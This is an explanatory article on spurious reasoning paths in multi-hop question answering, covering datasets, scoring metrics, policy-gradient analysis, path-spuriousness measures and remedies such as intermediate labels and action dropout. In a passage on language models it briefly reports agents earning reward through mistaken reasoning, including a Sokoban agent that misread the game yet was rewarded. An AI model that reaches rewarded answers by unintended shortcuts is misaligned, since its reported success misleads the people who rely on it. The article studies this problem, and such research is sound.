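# Spurious reasoning in multi-hop question answering trained only on final answers, and intermediate labels as a remedy

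## Multi-hop questions and what a final answer tells the learner

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system has to join two or more facts, using each one to find the next, to answer a question. *Improving Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering by Learning Intermediate Supervision Signals* (He, Lan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question that asks for the genres of films starring the actors in *The Nine Lives of Fritz the Cat*. The system has to find the actors in that film, then the films they starred in, then the genres of those films. Each step is a hop. The actors and films found on the way are intermediate entities, and the whole sequence from question to answer is a reasoning path.

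Another path to the correct genre goes from the same film to its directors instead of its actors, then to other films linked to those directors, and finally to the genre of those films. He et al. show two such paths. They are spurious because they reach the right answer without following the relations the question asks about. Anyone who checks only the genre will mark them correct, and most training data includes only the final answer.

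The word "hop" has a looser meaning than the example suggests. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) defines a multi-hop question as one whose answer follows from at least two pieces of context combined, and a hop as one step in an ordered chain of those pieces. Its examples include comparisons, such as whether Argentina or Brazil has won more soccer World Cups. The two look-ups in that question are independent, and only the final comparison uses both.

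### Graphs and passages

Researchers study these questions in two main settings. In one, the facts sit in a knowledge graph, a collection of triples that each link two entities by a named relation. The graph behind the film question holds 134,741 triples, according to *Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (2024), with relations such as "starred_actors", "directed_by" and "has_genre". The correct path starts at the topic entity, the film named in the question. It follows "starred_actors" to people, the same relation backwards to other films, and "has_genre" to the answer. Replacing the first relation with "directed_by" would lead to directors instead of actors. Researchers can write down a path in the graph and run it to see where it ends.

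In the other setting, the facts are in ordinary prose. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) includes a question about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* was released. One Wikipedia paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and another says Wood was in the band Malfunkshun. Wood is the intermediate entity, which work on text often calls a bridge entity. The system may receive a few passages that contain the facts, mixed with irrelevant ones called distractors, or it may have to search a whole corpus. HotpotQA has a version of each, with ten paragraphs per question in the first and the opening paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles in the second. Paths are harder to identify in this setting, because a model can read all ten paragraphs at once and return "Malfunkshun" without producing Wood's name.

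### Six datasets and their intermediate information

Six datasets account for much of the evidence on spurious reasoning. They differ most in what they contain besides the answer.

| Dataset | Source of facts | Questions | Hops | Intermediate information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | film knowledge graph | over 400,000 | 1 to 3 | none |
| WebQuestionsSP | Freebase graph | 4,737 | up to 2 | database query |
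| ComplexWebQuestions | Freebase graph, web snippets | 34,689 | up to 4 | database query |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 112,779 | mostly 2 | supporting sentences |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Wikipedia and Wikidata | 192,606 | 2 or 4 | supporting sentences, triples |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia | 24,814 | 2 to 4 | sub-questions, their answers, paragraphs |

The film question comes from MetaQA, which Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2017) released in *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* for training on questions and answers alone. The dataset has no labels for intermediate steps, but its questions follow templates, so He and colleagues could work backwards from the templates to the correct entities at each hop. This makes MetaQA convenient for checking a model's steps.

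Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) created WebQuestionsSP in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* by having annotators build an executable query for every question that could be answered from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. The query for "who voiced meg on family guy?" starts at the character Meg Griffin and follows a chain of relations to an actor. It also requires that the series be *Family Guy* and that the performance be a voice role. In *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) lengthened these queries automatically and paid crowd workers to put the results into natural English. One question in the resulting dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, asks where the river that rises in Shannon Pot ends. Each question comes with its query, which amounts to a complete path to the answer, but Talmor and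 Berant's own models did not use it.

To build HotpotQA, crowd workers read two Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences they had relied on as supporting facts. These facts are unordered and don't identify Andrew Wood as the link. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents 2WikiMultiHopQA, which adds the reasoning path itself as triples. Its question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter has two triples, which state that the 7th Earl's father was the 6th Earl and that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th.

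*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds its questions from existing single-hop ones, after filtering out pairs that a model could solve without the first answer. Each question therefore comes with its component questions and their answers. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three parts: where Giles died (Belfast), what part of the UK Belfast is in (Northern Ireland), and what currency Northern Ireland uses (the pound sterling). Each part also has its own supporting paragraph.

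The text datasets are still in everyday use. *KGCaRe* (2026) reports results on HotpotQA, and *ConRAG* (2026) works with both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Final-answer supervision

Under final-answer supervision, the training data consist of pairs (q, a), where q is a question and a is its reference answer. The reasoning path z is a latent variable, meaning that it is not in the data and the model has to supply it. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) works through the mathematics for systems that translate sentences into small programs, and the same mathematics applies to a walk through a graph.

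The model assigns each path a probability p(z | q). Running a path is mechanical, so a given path either ends at a or does not. The probability that the model gives to the answer is then a plain sum:

p(a | q) = Σ p(z | q), taken over every path z that ends at a.

Training adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of this sum across all the pairs.

Suppose a model answering the film question gives probability 0.1 to the correct path, through actors, 0.6 to the paths through directors that reach the same genre, and 0.3 to paths that end somewhere else. The answer gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, for a loss of −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If a second model gives 0.6 to the path through actors and 0.1 to the paths through directors, the answer still gets 0.7 and the loss is the same. Had the training pair been (q, z), the question with its correct relation path, the loss would have been 2.30 for the first model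 and 0.51 for the second. He and colleagues call this kind of pair the ideal form of training data.

So a single pair (q, a) cannot distinguish the two models, though other questions might. He et al. also trace their base model on a question about the genres of films by the screenwriter of *The Music Lovers*. At the first hop, the model assigned probability 0.51 to the screenwriter, Melvyn Bragg, and 0.48 to the director, Ken Russell. It ended on "Drama" when the reference answer was "War". Here the error along the path changed the answer, so comparing the answer with the reference exposes it. How much an answer reveals about the path depends on how often wrong paths lead to the same answer as the right one.

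The data may not even identify the topic entity, where the reasoning starts. The MetaQA paper by Zhang and colleagues also treats this entity as latent and sums over every entity the question might be about.

In text, the path is a sequence of passages or sub-answers, and for a language model it may be written reasoning. A model that reads ten paragraphs in one pass has no explicit path z to sum over, but its training pair contains just as little information about the path. An intermediate label is anything that adds this information, such as a supporting fact, a sub-answer or a relation path.

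### How researchers score answers

Exact match, the strictest common measure, gives 1 if the predicted answer is the same string as the reference and 0 otherwise. It can therefore mark correct answers wrong. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a WebQuestionsSP item whose reference answer is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong. Some datasets reduce this problem by listing accepted aliases.

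F1 gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of the predicted words that appear in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference words that appear in the prediction, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "President Barack Obama" and the system returns "Barack Obama", then P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Many graph questions have several correct answers, and for these researchers apply the same formula to sets of entities instead of words.

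Hits@1 suits systems that rank candidate entities. It is the share of questions for which the top-ranked entity is a correct answer.

All three are computed only from the predicted answer and the reference answer, so the path z can affect the score only by changing the answer. Answers can be much more accurate than the intermediate steps. The base model of He and colleagues reached 98.9% Hits@1 on MetaQA's three-hop questions, but its precision at the first hop was 61.0%, so roughly four in ten of the intermediate entities it selected there were wrong.

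That 98.9% is also strange because many of the reference answers are wrong. *Querying Knowledge via Multi-Hop English Questions* (Gao, Fodor and Kifer, 2019) reports 8,062 wrong reference answers among the 14,274 three-hop test questions. Gao and colleagues traced 4,705 of these to films that share a title, such as the three called *Jane Eyre*, which MetaQA doesn't distinguish. The rest are partly an estimate, since they checked about half of them by hand. A model that uses a graph with the same films merged will probably reproduce these mistakes and be marked correct. In other graph datasets, the 2025 audit judged only 52% of 100 sampled WebQuestionsSP answers correct, and 49% of 300 from ComplexWebQuestions. A high score on these datasets therefore shows that a model agrees with the reference answers, but not necessarily that its answers are correct.

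Two of the text datasets have measures that score evidence as well as answers. Yang and colleagues also ask a system to name its supporting sentences, and they multiply the precisions for answer and evidence, and likewise the recalls, before computing a joint F1. Joint exact match requires both parts to be perfect. On the development questions in the ten-paragraph version, their baseline got 44.4% of answers exactly right, but only 11.6% with exactly the right sentences as well. Part of that drop reflects disagreement about which sentences count, since human workers reached only 52.3% on joint exact match in a sample of 1,000 questions. Ho and colleagues extend the joint score to triples. But these measures are optional, and plenty of work reports only the answer score. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, uses MuSiQue's sub-questions to help build the training data, but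 at evaluation the model answers directly and is scored by exact match.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Many systems that walk graphs or run searches learn by trial and error, so terms from reinforcement learning come up often. The system is called an agent. At each step it is in a state and picks an action, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one full run. At some point the agent receives a reward, which is a number, and the goal of training is to maximize its average.

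In the usual graph version, as He and colleagues describe it, the state is the question plus the current entity, and an action follows one of the relations leading out of that entity. The reward comes at the end and is 1 if the last entity is a correct answer and 0 if not. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. A search agent is a language model that alternates written reasoning with search queries. Its state is the text so far, its actions are the words and queries it produces next, and its outcome reward is typically the exact match or F1 score of its answer.

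This is also final-answer supervision. The expected reward for a question is the sum of p(z | q) over all the paths that earn a reward, and Guu and colleagues point out that this equals the earlier p(a | q). The only difference is that reinforcement learning adds these probabilities across questions, while likelihood training multiplies them.

The standard way to improve a policy is a policy gradient method, of which REINFORCE is the classic example. The agent samples some episodes, and the training algorithm shifts the model's parameters in proportion to

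(R − c) × the gradient of log p(z | q),

where R is the episode's reward and c is a baseline, often something like the average reward, that makes the estimate less noisy. The log-probability of a path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. Every action in an episode therefore gets the same multiplier. If the agent goes from the film to a director, on to another film and then to the right genre, the move to the director earns exactly as much credit as the move to the genre.

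Outcome rewards are also sparse, because early in training most episodes earn nothing. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) surveys attempts to supplement them, known as reward shaping. One system gives partial credit when the answer is of the right type, such as a person when the question asks for a person, but this credit still depends only on the end of the path. Another scores each triple as the agent adds it, by how closely it matches the meaning of the question, with help from hand-written rules. This is a step reward, a reward for an intermediate action, and it requires a way to tell good intermediate actions from bad ones when the dataset doesn't label them.

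## Spurious paths and why training on answers can favour them

A spurious path is a reasoning path that ends at the right answer without expressing what the question asks. For example, a path may reach a film's genre through its directors when the question asks about its actors. Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*, give another example, in which the query asks for Barack Obama's birthplace. The path goes from Obama to John McCain by the relation "endorsedBy", from McCain to the United States by "liveIn", and from there to Hawaii, because the graph places Hawaii in the United States. Hawaii is the right answer, but none of these relations concerns birth, and in a fuller graph they would lead just as easily to Ohio.

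Lin and colleagues work on knowledge graph completion, a task closely related to multi-hop question answering and used in much of the research on spurious paths. A query consists of a starting entity and one relation, such as Obama and "bornIn". The direct link is missing from the graph, so the agent has to infer it from other facts. The agent learns from the outcome reward alone.

### Three things that look similar

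A path can differ from the annotated path and still be valid. Many graphs store the same fact twice, once in each direction. For example, one path might go from a film to its director by "directed_by", and another might follow a "films directed" relation backwards, and both express the same question. A mismatch with the annotated path is therefore weak evidence that a path is spurious.

A random guess can also be right. A system that picks one of twenty genres at random will be right about one time in twenty, whatever the film. A spurious path is a procedure the system can reuse, and it may work on a large share of questions, since films that share a director often share a genre. A system may first find such a path through a lucky guess, but training can then make the system use it regularly.

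The third case is a valid path whose answer the dataset wrongly marks as false. Real graphs are missing many facts, so an agent can reason correctly, reach a correct entity and earn nothing because the training graph lacks the link that would confirm it. This is the opposite error, since a good path goes unrewarded. Lin and colleagues address it by changing the reward to

R = R_b + (1 − R_b) × f,

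where R_b is the usual reward of 0 or 1, and f is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the proposed answer is true. An unconfirmed but plausible answer now earns partial credit. But f looks only at the start, the query relation and the end, so the walk through McCain still earns the full reward of 1.

### Measuring how spurious a path is

If the walk through McCain reached Hawaii by coincidence, the same relations should usually lead somewhere wrong. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, turn this idea into a number. Their method finds every walk in the graph that begins at the same entity and follows the same relations in the same order. Path Spuriousness (PS) is then

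PS = 1 − (walks that end at a correct answer) / (all such walks).

In their example, the question is where a man named Tom studied, and MIT is one correct answer. A path through Tom's teachers to their workplaces leads to MIT and a high school. Tom studied at both, so PS is 0. Another path goes to Tom's country of birth, then to other people born there, and then to universities they have visited. It leads to MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Two of the three are wrong, so PS is 2/3. A third path goes through Tom's friends to the universities where they studied, MIT and Stanford. Only MIT is right, so PS is 1/2.

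Jiang and colleagues also use this measure in training. In one version, the reward is the smaller of the ordinary reward for the answer and the average of that reward over all walks with the same start and relations. The table shows 100 × (1 − mean PS) for the paths that reached the correct answers, so a higher number means the paths were less spurious on average. UMLS is a small graph of medical concepts, Kinship records family relations, and the other three are larger general graphs. MINERVA is an earlier agent that learns from the plain 0-or-1 reward, and AMIE+ is a program that mines logical rules from a graph.

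| System | UMLS | Kinship | FB15K-237 | WN18RR | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 68.6 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 71.9 | 81.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | 65.3 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 87.3 | 74.4 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
| AMIE+ | 92.1 | 76.7 | 68.8 | 99.2 | 95.1 |

The new reward raised the path score substantially on four of the five graphs, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy here is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, usually multiplied by 100. Compared with Lin and colleagues' system, MRR fell from 94.2 to 93.2 on UMLS and from 86.8 to 85.0 on Kinship, and rose from 71.9 to 73.5 on NELL-995.

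Jiang et al. take AMIE+'s high PS scores as a sign that PS works, because mined rules are usually sensible. That check is partly circular, because AMIE+ keeps a rule only if a large enough share of its predictions are true, which is close to what PS measures.

PS cannot detect one kind of spurious path. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of someone's sibling. The correct path is "sibling", then "nationality". But when the siblings share a nationality, as they usually do, the shorter path "nationality" reaches exactly the same answers. Every walk along it ends at a correct answer, and its PS is 0, the best possible score. PS covers only walks from the question's starting person, so it leaves out other people whose siblings have a different nationality from their own.

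Gao and colleagues tested how often this kind of ambiguity matters. They sampled 200 training questions with more than one path to a correct answer from each of WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions, and ranked the paths by how well their end points matched the full set of answers. The top path was the annotated one for 71.3% of the WebQuestionsSP questions but only 22.2% of the ComplexWebQuestions ones. Some of the other top paths may have been valid alternatives, so these numbers may overstate the problem somewhat. Much of the missing information was in other questions, since a model that learned to score paths from the same answers, pooled across many questions, picked the annotated path 90.2% and 71.8% of the time, respectively.

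PS can also make a sound path look spurious when a fact is missing. It is less informative on sparse graphs, where most paths have few other walks to compare with. Entities in NELL-995 have fewer than two links on average, and the new reward made almost no difference on that graph.

### Why the answer reward can strengthen the wrong path

Suppose a policy chooses among complete paths. It gives each path i a score θ_i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

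p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j).

Let R_i be the reward for path i, and let J = Σ p_i R_i be the expected reward. Raising θ_i increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂θ_i = p_i R_i − p_i Σ_j p_j R_j = p_i (R_i − J).

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use the same formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* to study what this kind of training converges to. If two paths earn the same reward, R_i − J is the same for both, so the path with the higher probability p_i gets the larger update.

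Suppose the right path starts with probability 0.1, a spurious path with 0.3, and all the others, which fail, with 0.6 in total. The right and spurious paths both receive a reward of 1, so the expected reward J is 0.4. The gradient is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 on the right path's score and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 on the spurious path's. Both scores rise, but the spurious path's rises faster, so the gap between them widens.

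This gets worse as training continues. If we treat the failing paths as one path and the policy follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, the right path has a probability of about 0.08 and the spurious path about 0.87 by the time the policy answers 95% of these questions correctly. After that, the right path's probability keeps shrinking towards zero, even though answer accuracy looks excellent throughout.

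With a label on the right path, training instead raises log p_right, whose gradient is 1 − p_i for the right path and −p_i for every other path. The gradient is therefore +0.9 for the right path and −0.3 for the spurious one, so the spurious path's higher starting probability no longer helps it.

Lin and colleagues point out that a query usually has more spurious paths than correct ones, so the agent tends to find a spurious one first, especially around entities with many links. If an untrained policy chooses evenly among the options at each step, a path with fewer steps also starts out much more probable than a longer one. Guu and colleagues give an example in which a short spurious program starts out about 100 times as probable as the longer correct one.

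Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Lin and colleagues' system. Early in training, its accuracy rose while its path score fell, most clearly on UMLS and Kinship.

The derivation also applies when the "path" is a language model's written reasoning, because it doesn't depend on graphs. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) traces spurious reasoning in language models to giving the same reward for all reasoning that reaches a correct answer. *RAGEN* (2025) includes an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. A language-model agent misread the game and planned to push the target itself, but its moves still put the box on the target, and it earned the reward.

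### When varied answers are enough

So far the spurious path has worked every time. Now suppose it reaches the right answer on only half of the questions, while the right path always does, and that all these questions share one policy. They might all follow the same template, for instance. The spurious path's average reward is then 0.5, and J = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two gradients are

- right path: 0.1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.075
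- spurious path: 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.075

The two paths' gradients are equal at first. Both paths take probability from the failing ones, so J rises, which lowers the spurious path's gradient more than the right path's. Once the right path has probability 0.11 and the spurious path 0.33, their gradients are about 0.080 and 0.074, and the right path keeps gaining on the spurious one. When J passes 0.5, the spurious path's gradient turns negative.

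Guu and colleagues make the same point about programs. If many training examples mention a yellow hat, the correct reading of "yellow hat" earns a reward in all of them. The spurious programs differ between examples, so their contributions may cancel out.

The starting probabilities still matter. If the right path begins at 0.01 instead of 0.1, its first gradient is 0.0084 and the spurious path's is 0.102, about twelve times as large. Mei and colleagues prove that a policy following the exact gradient will eventually settle on the best option, if one option has a strictly higher average reward than all the others, but this can take a long time. In one of their examples, three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The policy first moves towards the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

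In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples, which doesn't remove the problem. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that sampled training also converges in this simple setting, but with the same long plateaus and sensitivity to the starting point. Sampling can also miss the right path. If an agent tries eight paths per question, a path with probability 0.01 turns up for only about 8% of questions.

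Varied final answers can therefore distinguish the right path from the spurious one if the spurious path fails often enough in the training data, what the model learns on one question carries over to others, and the agent tries the right path often enough to learn that it works better. A large neural network may only partly meet the second condition, because it can learn to use the spurious path on exactly the questions where that path succeeds.

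No amount of training on answers can separate two paths that always earn the same reward. In the sibling example, this would happen if every sibling in the dataset shared the person's nationality. The guarantee of Mei and colleagues doesn't help here, because both paths are equally good by reward, and training favors the more probable one. The spurious path can also earn more reward than the right one. If missing facts limit the right path to a reward on 70% of questions and the spurious path earns one on 80%, the exact gradient favors the spurious path in the long run.

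### Likelihood instead of expected reward

REINFORCE raises the sum of J over the questions, while maximum marginal likelihood raises the sum of log J. The gradient of log J is the gradient of J divided by J, so maximum marginal likelihood gives more weight to questions the model usually gets wrong, where J is small.

Dividing by J does not change which path gets the bigger push on a single question, but it can matter a lot across questions. In the half-and-half example, J is 0.4 on the questions where both paths succeed and 0.1 on the questions where only the right path does. Each cell below gives the gradient on the right path's score, then the gradient on the spurious path's score.

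| Objective | Both paths succeed | Only the right path succeeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.06, 0.18 | 0.09, −0.03 | 0.075, 0.075 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.15, 0.45 | 0.90, −0.30 | 0.525, 0.075 |

The tie becomes a sevenfold advantage for the right path, because the questions that expose the spurious path are also the ones with a low J. GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards instead, so its result falls in between, at about 0.21 and 0.13.

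*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings likelihood training to language models. It shows that the gradient of log J is a sum over k of 1/k times the gradient of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The new method makes a small change to the algorithm, averaging over the successful samples instead of all samples. The objective gets closer to the likelihood as the number of samples grows, but the model still learns nothing from a question with no successful sample. Another popular method is to sample answers until one is correct and then train on that one. Davis and Recht, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), show that this also comes close to maximizing log J.

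All of these methods still need questions on which the spurious path fails. If the two paths always succeed together, the likelihood gradient is 0.45 for the spurious path and 0.15 for the other, so training still favours the spurious one.

### Searching more widely and sharing credit more evenly

Guu and colleagues studied the problem using SCONE, a dataset of small worlds that change as someone gives instructions. One instruction sends a man with a yellow hat to the spot just left of a woman dressed in blue. The training data include the world before and after, but not the program that makes the change. The correct program identifies the man by his hat and the destination by the woman's blue shirt. A spurious one selects whoever has a red shirt and moves him to position 1, which happens to give the same result. On average, they found at least 1,600 programs per example that produced the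 right final world, and almost none captured the meaning of the instructions.

Training only on final answers can favour spurious programs for two reasons. First, a policy mostly tries programs to which it already assigns high probability, so a correct program with a low probability stays undiscovered, and spurious programs that start with a higher probability get more of the reward. Second, even with perfect exploration, likelihood training weights each successful program by its current probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the credit.

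For exploration, they modify beam search, which builds programs one symbol at a time and keeps only the B most probable partial programs at each step. Their randomized version fills each of the B places with a random candidate with probability ε, and otherwise uses the most probable candidate remaining. Some improbable programs therefore stay in the beam long enough to earn a reward.

The paper introduces a "meritocratic" update that changes how credit is divided among successful programs. If likelihood training gives a successful program a share q of the credit, the update gives it a share proportional to q^β. Setting β = 1 leaves the shares unchanged, while β = 0 gives every successful program an equal share.

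In the running example, likelihood training splits the credit 0.25 to 0.75 between the right path and the spurious one. With β = 0, the split is 0.5 to 0.5. The gradient on each score is the path's credit minus its current probability, which gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the right path and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the spurious one. This is the first update so far that, without a label, gives the right path the bigger push on a question where both paths succeed. The difference in push disappears once the two paths are equally probable, so the update removes the spurious path's head start, but only other questions can then favour one path over the other.

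The table shows how often, in percent, the systems reached the right final world state after five instructions. Alchemy is about mixing liquids, Tangrams about rearranging shapes, and Scene about people moving around.

| Training method | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search, B = 32 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary beam search, B = 128 | 46.4 | 28.6 | 13.9 |
| Randomized, B = 32, ε = 0.15, β = 1 | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
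| Randomized, B = 32, ε = 0.15, β = 0 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Random exploration helped in all three domains, and it beat an ordinary search four times as wide. Equal credit helped in Scene, where people can be identified by hat, shirt or position, but it lowered the score by almost 11 points in Tangrams, where objects can be identified only by position. Guu and colleagues suggest that equal credit is most useful early in training, when the policy is still unreliable, and that β should perhaps rise towards 1 later.

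Their comparison of likelihood training and REINFORCE is less clear than the theory suggests. With tuned settings, likelihood training with ordinary beam search scored 47.3, 32.2 and 32.5 in the three domains, and REINFORCE scored 44.6, 37.3 and 33.9. But REINFORCE made progress only when the agent took some random actions, which also spreads credit more evenly. Their combined method scored 52.9, 37.1 and 46.2.

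These scores are all for the final world, so they don't directly measure how many programs were correct. Guu and colleagues did examine the programs for one training example in detail. Likelihood training with ordinary beam search gave a probability of 0.887 to a spurious program that referred to a person by position. The combined method spread its probability over many successful programs, and the most probable one, at 0.122, was correct. On test questions, the model trained with ordinary beam search referred to people only by position, while the one trained with the combined method also used their hats and shirts.

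### Blocking edges at random

Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to graphs with a simpler technique, action dropout. At each step of a training walk, it hides each outgoing link with probability α, and the agent chooses among the links that remain. If the agent has learned to favour the link from Obama to McCain, it will sometimes have to try another route because that link is hidden. The gradient still uses the unmasked policy.

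To see how much this helped, they trained the system again without it and measured MRR on development data.

| Version | UMLS | Kinship | FB15K-237 | WN18RR | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.0 | 75.0 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 78.8 |
| Without action dropout | 61.3 | 65.4 | 31.0 | 39.1 | 76.1 |
| Without the softer reward | 67.7 | 66.5 | 35.1 | 45.7 | 78.4 |

Removing action dropout lowered overall accuracy on every graph, and by more than removing the partial credit for plausible answers did. On FB15K-237, removing it lowered accuracy by 26% for relations that usually have several correct answers and by 11% for relations that usually have one. On NELL-995, accuracy rose by 2% for relations with several answers.

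But more exploration is not always better. The version without the softer reward visited slightly more distinct paths than the full system on every graph, and was less accurate on four of the five. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2020) argue in *GMH* that random blocking also becomes inefficient on long paths, because the number of possible walks grows exponentially and the mask is as likely to hide good links as bad ones. Their alternative is more likely to keep links to entities that a separate model rates as plausible answers to the query. This should help an agent reach the answer on longer paths, but a plausible entity can also lie on a spurious path.

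The Path Spuriousness scores don't support the idea that action dropout also led to better paths. Jiang and colleagues found that the system of Lin and colleagues was much more accurate than MINERVA on UMLS, with an MRR of 94.2 against 85.9, but had a lower path score, at 65.3 against 68.6. Its path score was also lower on three of the other four graphs. This comparison shows that a system can improve its answers a great deal without finding less spurious paths, but it can't show that dropout made the paths worse, because the two systems differ in other ways too.

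### What is left to repair

Randomized search and action dropout can lead the model to try a neglected path, and the meritocratic update can keep an early favorite from getting all the credit. These methods work best when the right path is rare at first but succeeds more often than the spurious one, as in the example where the spurious path fails half the time. They can't help when both paths succeed on every training question, because nothing in the data then distinguishes them. By giving successful paths equal credit, the meritocratic update may even preserve a spurious path that would otherwise have become less likely.

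Breaking such a tie requires information beyond the answer. One source is the wording of the question. Cheng and Lapata (2018), in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, train a second model to reconstruct the question from the program, on the theory that a program with the right meaning makes the original words easier to recover. A path that contains only "nationality" gives such a model no basis for producing the word "sibling". Other sources are extra data on which the spurious path gives a wrong answer, and labels on the steps.

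Recent results also suggest that rewarding correct answers alone adds little once a model has learned which paths to prefer. In *Reward on Path*, Gao and colleagues first trained a language model to imitate the preferences of their path scorer, and it reached an answer F1 of 80.8 on WebQuestionsSP and 61.5 on ComplexWebQuestions. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the scores were 80.6 and 61.0. When the reward also depended on the path's score, they rose to 81.9 and 62.8.

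## Questions that can be answered without all their hops

A spurious path in a knowledge graph must still be a chain of relations, but a model answering from text can skip a hop altogether. One HotpotQA question asks what people used to call the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The intended solution combines a paragraph stating that the reserve protects the habitat of bonobos with another that gives the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal, and it includes the words "formerly called", so a reader can get the answer from that paragraph without learning what the reserve protects.

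Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* to argue that the need for several hops depends on the evidence as well as the question. HotpotQA's distractors are paragraphs that share words with the question. Here the words "Réserve Naturelle" brought in paragraphs about nature reserves, Caribbean islands and a town in Provence. All eight distractors compete with the first-hop paragraph rather than the second-hop one. If one of them had described another animal with a former name, the reader would have needed to know about the reserve.

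A shortcut is a feature of the question, the text or the model's memory that gives the answer without the intended hops. For search tasks, *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by treating a question as a set of conditions on the answer. For any subset P of those conditions, Ans(P) is the set of candidates that meet every condition in P. If Ans(P) contains only the right answer, P is "identifying", and a solver that checks P can ignore the other conditions. In the bonobo question, "an animal with a former name" is identifying among the ten paragraphs but not in all of Wikipedia. If one search using the question's own words can verify an identifying subset, the question needs only one search, however many hops its writer intended.

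The existence of a shortcut doesn't show that a particular model used it. A model that reads all ten paragraphs might go from the reserve to the bonobo, or straight to the only animal, and give the same answer either way. The experiments in this section mostly show that a model could skip a hop, and a different kind of test is needed to show that it did. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) calls skipping a hop disconnected reasoning when the model doesn't use one supporting fact to select another.

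### Reading one paragraph at a time

The first of these experiments date from 2019, when the leading systems used BERT, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. The scores are now outdated, but later researchers built on the tests.

Min and colleagues trained BERT to process the question with one paragraph at a time. For each of the ten paragraphs, the model produced a candidate answer and a score for "no answer here", and it returned the candidate with the lowest no-answer score. Nothing in one paragraph could affect how the model processed another. It reached 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's development questions, while the top four systems on the leaderboard scored between 68.06 and 69.76 on the hidden test questions.

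The model still scored 52.13 when Min et al. cut each question to five words, starting with the question word. The bonobo question, for example, became "What is the former name".

People could skip a hop too. The researchers gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, in which an intermediate entity links the two needed paragraphs. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1. A different group scored 82.06 after seeing the paragraph with the answer and the eight distractors, but not the other needed paragraph.

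To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand.

| Class | Share | Example, reworded | Is one paragraph enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | No, the distractors include other universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | Yes, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a post |
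| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | Yes, the company had only one founder |
| Single-hop | 8% | When did Poison release the album *Shut Up, Make Love*? | Yes, one sentence has all the information |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. With only 100 questions, the larger shares could be off by about nine percentage points either way.

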